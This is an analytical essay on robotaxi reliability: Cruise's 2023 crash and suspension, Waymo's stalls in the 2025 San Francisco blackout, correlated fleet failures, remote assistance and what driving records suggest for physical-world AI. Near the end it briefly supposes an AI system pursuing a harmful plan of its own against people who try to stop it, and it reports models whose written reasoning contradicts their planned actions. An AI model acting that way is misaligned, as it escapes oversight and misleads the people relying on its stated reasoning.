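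### The suspension, the recall and the end of the robotaxis

On October 24, 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several grounds, including that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide.

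The misrepresentation concerned the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about it before the company met regulators on October 3, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation is in the same filing as Exponent's review. Cruise planned to show regulators a video without explaining it. Internet trouble probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody at Cruise described the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the company meant to deceive regulators.

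Cruise later accepted a criminal charge over its written report. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company left the dragging out of the crash report it sent NHTSA the next day and out of a later report. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that deferred prosecution. For a month, anyone relying on those federal crash reports would have missed the dragging, which was the worst part of the collision.

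Cruise filed a recall on November 2 for 950 driverless systems and reported that all of them had the defect. It said the car would have stayed where it was with the new software, which it installed on its supervised test cars. The update corrected how the car responded after a collision, but Cruise mentioned no change in the recall to how the car anticipated one.

On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, not the collision. Koopman thinks Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging arguably did more than the collision to force it to shut down its operations. The end of the programme is therefore a poor measure of how bad the technical failure was, though it does show how much a company can lose over an event that barely changes its crash rate.

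### The San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on a Saturday before Christmas. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

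Waymo's cars were already designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for a reply in already jammed streets. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars had managed in the early stages and that the trouble grew as the power cut lasted into the evening.

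A backlog can grow quickly once cars ask for help faster than staff can answer. Suppose a team can answer ten requests a minute. At eight requests a minute, most cars get an answer promptly, but at twelve, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and the newest faces a 12-minute wait. That 50% rise in requests is enough to turn a minor delay into a blocked street, and cars stuck behind the first ones may need help too.

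During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stoppages, since one car could stop several times. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

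Emergency services also had trouble reaching the remote staff. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told state regulators stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Stoppages like these might have almost no effect on Waymo's injury rate.

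Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car had followed a cautious rule that Waymo adopted early in its deployment and that had worked in smaller outages. Waymo kept the rule as its fleet grew, and testing one car, or even a few dozen, would not have revealed the problem.

Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

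This remedy makes the cars ask for help less often, whereas Koopman wanted Cruise's cars to ask more often. Both can be right, because a car at a dark signal can usually treat the intersection as a four-way stop, while a car that has just hit something may have a person underneath it. But waiting for a human works only if someone is free to answer. If a Waymo had run someone over during the backlog, help could have come late unless the company answered such calls first.

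### Why identical software makes cars fail together

Human drivers make mistakes for different reasons, such as being tired, looking at a phone, or not knowing the rule for traffic lights that are out, so their mistakes are usually spread over many places and days. Cars running the same software tend to make the same decision in the same situation. If that decision is wrong for one of them, it is probably wrong for all of them.

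A shared weakness causes a mass failure only if many cars meet the trigger at about the same time. All 950 Cruise systems had the defect, but only one car had a pedestrian thrown in front of it. A power cut, by contrast, affects hundreds of intersections at once. A closed road can also affect several cars, as when seven Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones on one day. Waymo's cars also shared a remote assistance team, so requests from cars on one street could delay an answer to a car on another.

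Human drivers are not fully independent either. Dark traffic signals cause jams in cities without robotaxis, and Waymo blamed most of that evening's gridlock on the outage itself. But unlike the robotaxis, human drivers don't all wait for permission from the same office. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. He suggested this could be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

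### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose two companies each run 1,000 cars. In the independent fleet, every car has a 0.2% chance of stalling on a given day, whatever the others do. In the all-or-nothing fleet, there is a 0.2% chance each day that all 1,000 cars stall, and otherwise none do. Both fleets average two stalled cars a day.

| | Independent fleet | All-or-nothing fleet |
|---|---|---|
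| Average stalled cars per day | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 45 |
| Days with no stalled cars | 14% | 99.8% |
| Days with ten or more stalled cars | About one in 60 years | About one in 500 days |
| Chance of a whole year with no stalled cars | Practically zero | 48% |

The all-or-nothing fleet has an even chance of going a year without a mass stall. An observer would have to watch it for about 1,500 days, or just over four years, to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Doubling the number of cars would double the miles but wouldn't shorten the wait, because the cars all stall together or not at all, so each day is only one test. Operating in ten cities would shorten the wait for stalls with local triggers, such as power cuts, but not for stalls caused by a bad update that reaches every city.

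The two fleets average the same number of stalls, but the all-or-nothing fleet causes about 500 times as much obstruction. If crews can clear 20 cars an hour, a car that stalls alone blocks the road for about three minutes. After a mass stall, the last car waits 50 hours and the average car about 25.

Real fleets lie between these extremes. If n is the number of cars, p the chance that each stalls on a given day and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two cars, the variance of the daily number of stalls is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. In the independent fleet ρ is 0, and in the all-or-nothing fleet it is 1. With 1,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times what it would be if the cars stalled independently. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to detect by comparing two cars, but its effect grows with the size of the fleet.

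### How quickly a fix can spread

The main reply is that shared software also lets a company fix every car at once, whereas human drivers learn almost nothing from each other's crashes. Cruise did this after one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible link, at about 10 mph. The front section had gone out of view, and the car predicted the rear section's movement from where it expected the front to go, so it braked too late. Cruise says in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that it built, tested and installed a fix across the fleet within two days.

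This argument is strong when cars encounter the trigger one at a time, because one car fails and the rest get the fix before they encounter it. It is weaker for a power cut, which can stall much of a fleet within hours. Waymo's school-bus and freeway updates each took nearly two weeks to reach every car.

Without repairs, each of the two fleets in the example would average about 3,650 stalls in five years. Suppose each fleet's stalls have a single cause, and an update removes it ten days after the first stall. The independent fleet would then have about 20 stalls and the all-or-nothing fleet about 1,000. The update would be worth having in both cases, but in the all-or-nothing fleet it would come too late to prevent the worst day, when all the cars stall at once.

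Fast updates can also spread a new fault. In 2025, a Waymo release made its cars drive past stopped school buses. A company can limit this risk by updating a few cars first, although the others then keep their old faults for longer. Updating in stages would not have prevented the backlog of confirmation requests during the power cut, because Waymo's cars had been sending these requests at dark traffic signals since its early deployment.

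## Did the cars become more capable, or were they kept to easier driving?

A falling failure rate doesn't prove that the software drives better. The cars may be on easier roads or parked during storms, or they may have better maps or more help from staff. New kinds of failure also become rarer as the cars drive more, even without repairs, because more kinds have already been seen.

To tell whether the cars became more capable, a company would have to run old and new software on the same roads in the same weather, with the same maps and human help. Outsiders can't do this on public streets, but Waymo's researchers have run a similar comparison in simulation.

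### Waymo's scaling study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 neural networks to predict, from five seconds of a traffic scene, how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The training data came from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles.

The researchers scored each network by its loss, which is lower when the network gives a higher probability to what the road users actually did. For the best network at each of seven computing budgets, the loss fitted the formula

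L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, a and b are fitted constants (b is negative), and L∞ is a floor that more computing cannot lower. With ten times the computing, the best network was about 4.3 times as large and learned from about 2.8 times as many examples.

Good predictions don't guarantee good driving, so the researchers also let the networks steer a simulated car for 30 seconds per run. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing rose, again along a power law with a floor. Every network faced the same scenarios with the same kind of map and no remote staff, so the improvement must have come from the networks.

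Because of the floor, more computing alone may never eliminate rare failures. Suppose a network fails 1,000 scenarios, of which 400 are the floor, and each tenfold increase in computing halves the rest. Failures would fall to 700, then 550, then 475, but never below 400. The measured floor may be an artefact, however. Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect that it comes from the limited data, overlapping examples and a simplified description of each scene. Some "failures" may also be reasonable driving that differed from what the human did.

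The seven budgets spanned only a little more than two orders of magnitude, which Baniodeh and colleagues consider too narrow to establish a power law for driving failures. The networks received the positions of road users, the shape of the road and the state of traffic lights, but apparently nothing about standing water, smoke or an officer's hand signals. The study is therefore good evidence that more data and computing improve ordinary driving, but very weak evidence about the failures behind Waymo's recent recalls.

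Comparing Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems would help show whether the cars became more capable, if both drove in the same city over the same months and Waymo reported crashes and miles for each. The recalls link both generations to the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, so the newer system still had that weakness. Without freeway mileage for each generation, the incidents don't show which one did worse.

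### Remedies that keep the cars away

Waymo has issued eight recalls since February 2024. In three of them, one over floods and two over closed freeway lanes, the company at least partly relied on narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are allowed to drive. This restriction keeps the cars away from such hazards without improving their ability to handle them.

A restriction can lower the failure rate a lot, even if it affects few miles. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, 2% of them in heavy rain. It has ten surprises per million miles in heavy rain and 0.5 per million elsewhere, for a total of 69. If the company parks the cars whenever heavy rain is forecast, 49 surprises remain over 98 million miles. The rate has fallen by 28%, although the software hasn't changed.

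Separate failure rates for each kind of road and weather, along with a record of when and where the service was closed, would reveal this effect. A rough substitute is the share of requested rides that Waymo completed in California. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, that share stayed between 95% and 96% in every quarter of 2025, so Waymo was evidently not turning away a large share of its customers. But people may not request rides while the service is closed, and the figure doesn't show whether a car took a slower route to avoid a freeway.

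*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 in one quarter in the summer of 2026, although the cars drove 18% more miles. These figures count any contact, however minor. The improvement is real, but easier driving might help explain it, because most of the extra miles were empty and an empty car makes no stops to pick up or drop off passengers.

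| Measure | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 | 41% lower |
| Collisions per million miles with a rider aboard | 17.5 | 11.6 | 34% lower |
| Collisions per 100,000 rides | 6.9 | 4.9 | 29% lower |
| Remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 | None |

The second row gives the collision rate per mile with a rider aboard, assuming that every collision happened on those miles. Even on that extreme assumption, the rate fell by about a third, so the empty miles explain only a small part of the drop.

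Easier streets might explain more of the fall. The area covered by Waymo's filing grew from five counties to 18 during the quarter, and riders took longer trips. Trip counts for each neighbourhood are redacted, so outsiders can't compare the same streets before and after. A quarter is also a short period. The rate per 100,000 rides was about 6.2 a year earlier and 7.1 at the end of 2025, so the fall over the full year was closer to 20%.

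### Maps and plain experience

Map errors can cause failures, and map changes can help prevent them. A mislabelled lane edge contributed to the crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and Waymo changed both its map and its software after a car hit a utility pole. Waymo often combines the two kinds of change. In June 2026, for example, it improved both its information about planned freeway closures and the cars' ability to recognise them, so the three quiet months that followed could have been due to either. A company could measure the map's contribution by driving the same software over the same route before and after a map update.

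If a company stopped updating its cars' software and kept driving them on the same roads, new kinds of failure per mile would still fall as the miles added up, but total failures per mile would stay the same. A fall in total failures per mile therefore needs an explanation other than accumulated miles, such as better software or easier driving.

Self-driving software can become more capable when engineers train it on past driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some networks only on the movements of other road users, and these networks could still predict how the Waymo car would move. Ten miles of observing others helped as much as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. A company could therefore learn something about a new city from the people who already drive there. However, all the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so the result may not hold for traffic recorded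 in other ways.

### What remote staff do

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous scene, it can send a request to a pool of remote staff. An agent answers or suggests a path, usually within seconds, and then moves on to another car's request. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. The car stays in control and can reject the advice. Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

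Companies described these arrangements in letters to U.S. Senator Edward Markey, which his office published together. The driverless-truck company Aurora (2026) said that a truck that gets no answer would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff can do more. According to the company's letter, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

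Markey also asked how often staff help and how often their help changes what the car does. These two numbers would make it much easier to separate the cars' own capability from human help. All seven companies refused to say how often staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called its figures trade secrets but said that requests per mile had fallen materially. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

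The number of remote agents puts only a loose limit on how often the cars get help, so it doesn't prove that help is rare. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars and 340 miles of driving an hour for each agent. Nobody could supervise 43 cars continuously, but an agent who spent 30 seconds on each request could answer 120 an hour, or about one for every three miles driven.

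Hubbard's figures are more informative. Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops that involved remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles. These may be what the state calls stoppage events, which Waymo (2026) describes as stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help, though it adds that the help is not always necessary. If they are stoppage events, the count leaves out all the shorter requests for help.

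There were about 800 of these stops for every collision, so if just one stop in 800 would have ended in a collision without help, the collision rate would have doubled. Even that share seems unlikely, because the car is already standing still and the staff are not there to prevent crashes in real time. When help ran short during the San Francisco power cut, the main result was blocked streets. Remote assistance probably does more to keep the service running than to prevent crashes.

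The number of stops per mile didn't change, which also makes it less likely that extra human help caused the summer's fall in collisions. But the flat rate gives no sign that the cars were becoming more independent, at least in the situations that held them up longest.

Remote staff can also cause failures. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it.

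### The companies missing from the record

Most of the evidence so far comes from Waymo, the only company that publishes its driverless mileage in full. A company with a good record has more reason to publish, so the industry's overall rates may be worse than the available ones.

Cruise's departure probably lowered the industry's average crash rate without any car getting better. Of the 159 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, IIHS attributed 89 to Waymo, 50 to Cruise, ten to Zoox and ten to other companies. The mileage figures reported for Cruise add up to less than 10 million for those years. Even at 10 million, its rate would have been five crashes per million miles, about four times Waymo's driverless rate. Unreported testing elsewhere would lower that estimate, and Cruise drove mainly in San Francisco, where people also crash more often,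 but the gap is large enough that the average would still have fallen when Cruise left. Waymo then became the sole source of California's paid robotaxi data, according to Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis* (2025).

Abdelhalim (2026) points out in *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles* that the remaining public reports are heavily redacted at the operators' request. Other companies' records contain even less information.

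| Fleet | Crashes | Driverless miles | Crash descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 201 in California, July to September 2026 | 33.3 million in California in the same quarter | Public |
| Tesla robotaxis | 43 from July 2025 to September 2026, 24 of them driverless | Nearly 2 million through September 2026 | Withheld until 2026 |
| Zoox | 10 police-reportable, 2021 to 2024 | Not published in full | Public |
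| Chinese fleets in China | Outside the U.S. records | Outside the U.S. records | Outside the U.S. records |

The crash counts follow different rules, so the rows are not a ranking.

For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator to redact every crash description in its federal reports. It released all 17 descriptions in the spring of 2026, and according to Electrek, they showed that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. Withholding them had made Tesla's record look worse than it was, at least on blame.

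Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by January 2026, mostly with a safety monitor aboard (Grzelewski, 2026, *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*). Tesla then began running cars without monitors. In July its AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). But the driverless cars had six reported crashes by the end of June, so the claim depends heavily on what Tesla counts as "notable".

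*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, is the source of the crash counts. Driverless crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September, which it calls a surge. But if Tesla counts miles consistently, about four-fifths of the driverless miles came after the July announcement, while August and September had only 15 of the 24 crashes, so the crash rate per mile was probably flat or falling. The overall rate was about 12 crashes per million miles, roughly twice Waymo's 2026 rate in Los Angeles, though the cities differ and 24 crashes is a small sample.

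Five of Tesla's 43 crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself, so these crashes show a limit of the automated system even though a human made the final mistake. Motorhead found no similar case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

At least one Tesla failure was a repeat. Electrek (2026) reports that a robotaxi in Dallas hit a metal chain at a parking lot entrance eight months after one in Austin had done the same. Waymo had recalled its own cars over gates and chains in May 2025, before Tesla's service opened, but that repair evidently did nothing for Tesla's cars.

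Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and that the two with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard. The crash count is a poor measure of severity. Even a federal report marked "hospitalization" can describe a car hitting a pothole at 29 mph, after which a rider said they had sought medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*).

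In October 2026 NHTSA also began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petition relies on three videos. NHTSA's notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars.

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox in Las Vegas drove into a fire scene hidden by thick smoke, before emergency crews had put out cones. The car tried to turn away, braked hard and stopped, and remote staff then told it to reverse. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no earlier case like it in its fleet (IT之家's *感知系统缺陷导致车辆冲进火场，亚马逊召回105辆Zoox无人出租车* (2026)). Zoox recalled all its cars (Barmann's *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (2026)), a fleet of only 105. Without their mileage, nobody can tell whether new kinds of failure are more common at Zoox than at Waymo.

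The federal and California reports don't cover driving in China, so they can't be used to tell whether fleets there have the same kinds of failure. Human help may also complicate any comparison, because if a person steers remotely through the hardest moments, a low crash rate partly measures that person's skill. In its letter, Waymo contrasts its own practice with that of unnamed Chinese and American companies that use remote driving.

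### How much of the improvement is capability?

Capability explains most of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,024 expected from people driving on the same streets. A generous allowance for easier driving and remote help would assume that a fifth of the human crashes happened in conditions Waymo avoids, and that remote staff prevented as many injury crashes as the cars actually had. Waymo's cars would then have 366 injury crashes compared with 819 for human drivers, which is still 55% fewer, so about two-thirds of the reduction would remain.

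Greater capability can explain much less of the change over time, because the injury rate relative to human drivers has barely moved since 2023. Waymo's main gain has been to keep that rate low over far more miles and in more cities, which probably required better software as well as new maps and more staff. The fall in minor collisions in the summer of 2026 may also reflect better driving, but Waymo would have to publish figures for the same streets over time to confirm it.

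The case that the cars became more capable is weakest for rare failures. In early December 2026, Waymo's cars still could not reliably stay out of closed freeway lanes.

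## What does the driving record say about other AI systems acting in the physical world?

People draw opposite lessons from self-driving cars about what will happen when more capable AI systems run laboratories, building sites or household robots. Some think data and skilled engineering made surprises rarer, and expect a far more capable system to face even fewer. Others think surprises returned whenever the cars entered new territory, and expect them to keep occurring when AI systems carry out ambitious plans in the physical world.

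### Two readings of the same record

Waymo's own account is close to the optimistic reading. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a cycle in which software flags poor driving, the company retrains its models on those cases, and simulation checks the result. Waymo says this lets it "systematically address the long tail". But it does not think a more capable model would be enough. It says that nobody can find every edge case on the road, and that driverless miles reveal novel situations that simulation or human supervision might hide.

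In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that pure end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has an interest in this view, because it has more driverless experience than its rivals. Axios adds that rapid advances in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

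The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a stronger version of the optimistic case when he interviewed the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in October 2025. On this view, much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves a car down the road, which language and vision models now provide "for free". Taking AI into a new field should therefore be like taking a current self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Waymo's similar injury rates in five cities fit that comparison, but its year of trouble with closed freeway lanes does not.

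Koopman takes the opposite view, writing that edge cases are "here to stay" and that more cars driving more miles in more cities will meet more of them. He thinks companies are easily a decade from handling enough of them, if they ever can, and that they have already admitted as much by hiring remote staff to supply common sense. But part of his claim is true by definition. He counts any mistake without an equipment defect as an edge case, so edge cases would disappear only if the cars stopped making mistakes.

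Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI in general in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what a system can do and what people can depend on it to do. They expect this gap to slow the spread of AI wherever errors have serious consequences, even if the methods improve quickly.

### Karpathy's march of nines

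Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told Patel that progress in reliability is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99% of the time has two. He said each further nine takes the same amount of work as the last, and estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

His distrust of demonstrations comes from experience. In about 2014 he had a perfect ride in one of Google's cars and thought the technology was very close, but Waymo's public driverless service was still six years away. He expects a similar gap between demonstration and product wherever failure has serious consequences, including in software that holds people's private data.

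Karpathy's rule that each nine takes equal work is an intuition from his own work, and he gave no data for it. The rule is more hopeful than it sounds, because each nine removes 90% of the remaining failures. If improvement came from miles alone, the reliability growth curve with β = 0.5 would require 100 times the total miles for each nine. Waymo's mileage grew 12-fold in two years, and at that pace a 100-fold increase would take a little under four years. Each further nine would take the same amount of time only if the fleet's mileage kept growing that fast or engineers learned more from each mile.

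The number of nines also depends on what counts as a failure. In California in the summer of 2026, Waymo had 4.9 collisions per 100,000 rides, which is better than four nines. But its cars made about four stops involving remote assistance for every 100 rides. If each of those stops counts as a failure, the service has only one nine. Karpathy suspected that companies had moved the human "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

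### Plans that get one attempt

A failed robotaxi trip is one among millions, and engineers can often fix the cause before another car encounters the same situation. But some plans get only one attempt. Suppose such a plan has 200 independent steps, all of which must succeed. If each step works 99% of the time, the plan has a 13% chance of success. That chance rises to 82% if each step works 99.9% of the time, and to 98% at 99.99%.

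*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested whether four general-purpose AI models could steer a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a parking lot, with up to three attempts each. The car could keep moving while the model was thinking. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. No other attempt got past the halfway point, so all four models would have failed if they had been allowed only one. Two of the four improved substantially when they could remember their earlier attempts.

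It is therefore too optimistic to judge plans that get only one attempt by the driving record. The record is a better guide if people can rehearse the steps separately, or if a unique project consists mostly of familiar work. Rehearsal may still miss problems that appear only when the steps interact, as happened when Waymo's new predictions interacted with an older feature beside stopped school buses.

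### Stopping when something goes wrong

When a self-driving car cannot determine how to proceed, it can usually stop and wait for remote staff. A machine that could not pause would have to handle such situations by itself, and would sometimes fail.

Humanoid robots may not have a safe way to stop. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, points out that industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on somebody. Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, also describes a partial solution from his former company, which made robot arms whose motors acted as brakes when they lost power, so the arms didn't drop onto people underneath.

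This difference also makes the driving record too optimistic a guide, at least for aircraft, walking robots and other machines that are dangerous to switch off while they are moving. For a robot arm on a laboratory bench, stopping may be even easier than it is for a car. Stopping doesn't always solve the problem for cars either, as the San Francisco power cut showed. Brooks asks what would happen after an earthquake, when the mobile network might be down and the people who rescue stuck cars might have to look after themselves.

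### How quickly mistakes become visible

Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. The process took a few hours for AlphaZero but over two decades for self-driving, because safety limited how far companies could expand the driving in each round.

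Driving provides faster feedback than most physical work. A car that misreads a row of cones drives into the closed lane within seconds, and a large fleet may encounter another row the same day. A flaw in a building's foundation or a drug's side effect may take years to appear. Rare failures are probably easier to eliminate than the driving record suggests in tasks that engineers can simulate accurately, and harder to eliminate in tasks whose results arrive slowly.

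Fast feedback doesn't guarantee a fast repair, though, as Waymo's trouble with closed lanes showed.

### Roads with few opponents

Other drivers make mistakes, but few of them want a robotaxi to fail. Some people, however, have deliberately disabled robotaxis by putting a traffic cone on the hood. Karpathy expects other kinds of AI to face similar interference.

An opponent can make a rare failure frequent. A weakness that a car meets by chance once every 100 million miles has almost no effect on its crash rate, but someone who discovers the weakness could trigger it every day in any car with the same software. The missing-mass estimate doesn't work here either, because it assumes that events occur at random.

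The driving record therefore greatly overstates how reliable AI systems would be at security, war and any other task that people are trying to disrupt. It would also overstate the reliability of an AI system pursuing a harmful plan of its own, since people who noticed would try to stop it.

### General models on rare driving scenes

The best reason to expect fewer surprises from more capable AI is that general models may be able to reason about situations that were not in their training data. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in Communications of the ACM that the safety of driverless cars depended too much on "the vagaries of data, and not enough on reasoning". Developers have since tried to add reasoning to the cars' software.

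Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that helps with rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can prompt the car to take another route even if the lane beside the fire is clear. Waymo says such models reason well but are too slow for real-time control and too poor at judging space to drive alone, so a faster system uses their output as hints.

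Researchers have also built tests from rare scenes, because ordinary driving data contains so few. *WOD-E2E* (2025), from Waymo, collects 4,021 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate set of 1,000 scenarios, including road closures, accidents and bad weather. It scores each planned path from 0 to 10, where 0 is a crash, 4 is a safe path that ignores the navigation instruction, and 10 is driving like an expert.

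| Model | Type | Average score | Scenarios in which the path matched every action the model had stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Driving, no stated reasoning | 3.3 | – |
| DMAD | Driving, no stated reasoning | 3.5 | – |
| AutoVLA | Driving, with reasoning | 3.1 | 29% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving, with reasoning | 5.1 | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose | 3.6 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.1 | 39% |
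| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.2 | 33% |

The three general-purpose models had no special training in driving, and none was its maker's most capable model. All three still scored higher than UniAD and DMAD, two systems built for driving. This is evidence for the optimistic reading, although the scores are low and the test did not simulate how other traffic would react.

But the paths the models planned often didn't match their written reasoning. A model might write that the lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer left, then plan a path straight ahead at the same speed. When the text and the path differed, the text usually described the better action for eight of the ten reasoning models that Wagner and colleagues tested. Alpamayo 2, a driving model from Nvidia, was one of the two exceptions. Its score hardly changed when the researchers hid its written reasoning from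 the part that plans the path, so the reasoning can't explain why Alpamayo 2 did better than the older systems.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) also found that how well a model reasoned in words was unrelated to how well it acted. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of questions about cause and effect in driving scenes correctly, and four did worse than chance.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) compares what six models planned in recordings of real traffic with and without pedestrians or stationary cars edited directly into the car's path. Two of the models reasoned in words. Their written reasoning usually called for slowing down or stopping for a pedestrian, but most of the time their plans did not include enough braking. Even in the best result, 62% of the plans were unsafe.

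A system can become more capable on average while getting worse at handling a rare emergency. Over three stages of training on ordinary driving, the driving model ReCogDrive's score on a standard test rose from 84 to 91. But at low speeds, the share of plans that it made safe by reacting to a standing pedestrian fell from 5% to 0.6%.

The same experiment also produced some of the best evidence for the optimists. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly retrained ReCogDrive's path planner on edited scenes in which it should brake. The model then also braked for animals, which were not in those scenes. Its share of safe plans rose from 7% to 54% on unedited images of a vehicle blocking the road, with the car's recorded speed altered to create an emergency. Its ordinary driving hardly changed.

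Theodoridis and colleagues suggest as an explanation that rare situations are endless but require only a few kinds of response. If so, one fix can work for many rare situations, and Koopman's heavy-tail calculation is too pessimistic. But emergency braking is an unusually simple response. At a row of cones, the car also has to work out which side to drive on, and the experiment did not test whether brief retraining would help with that.
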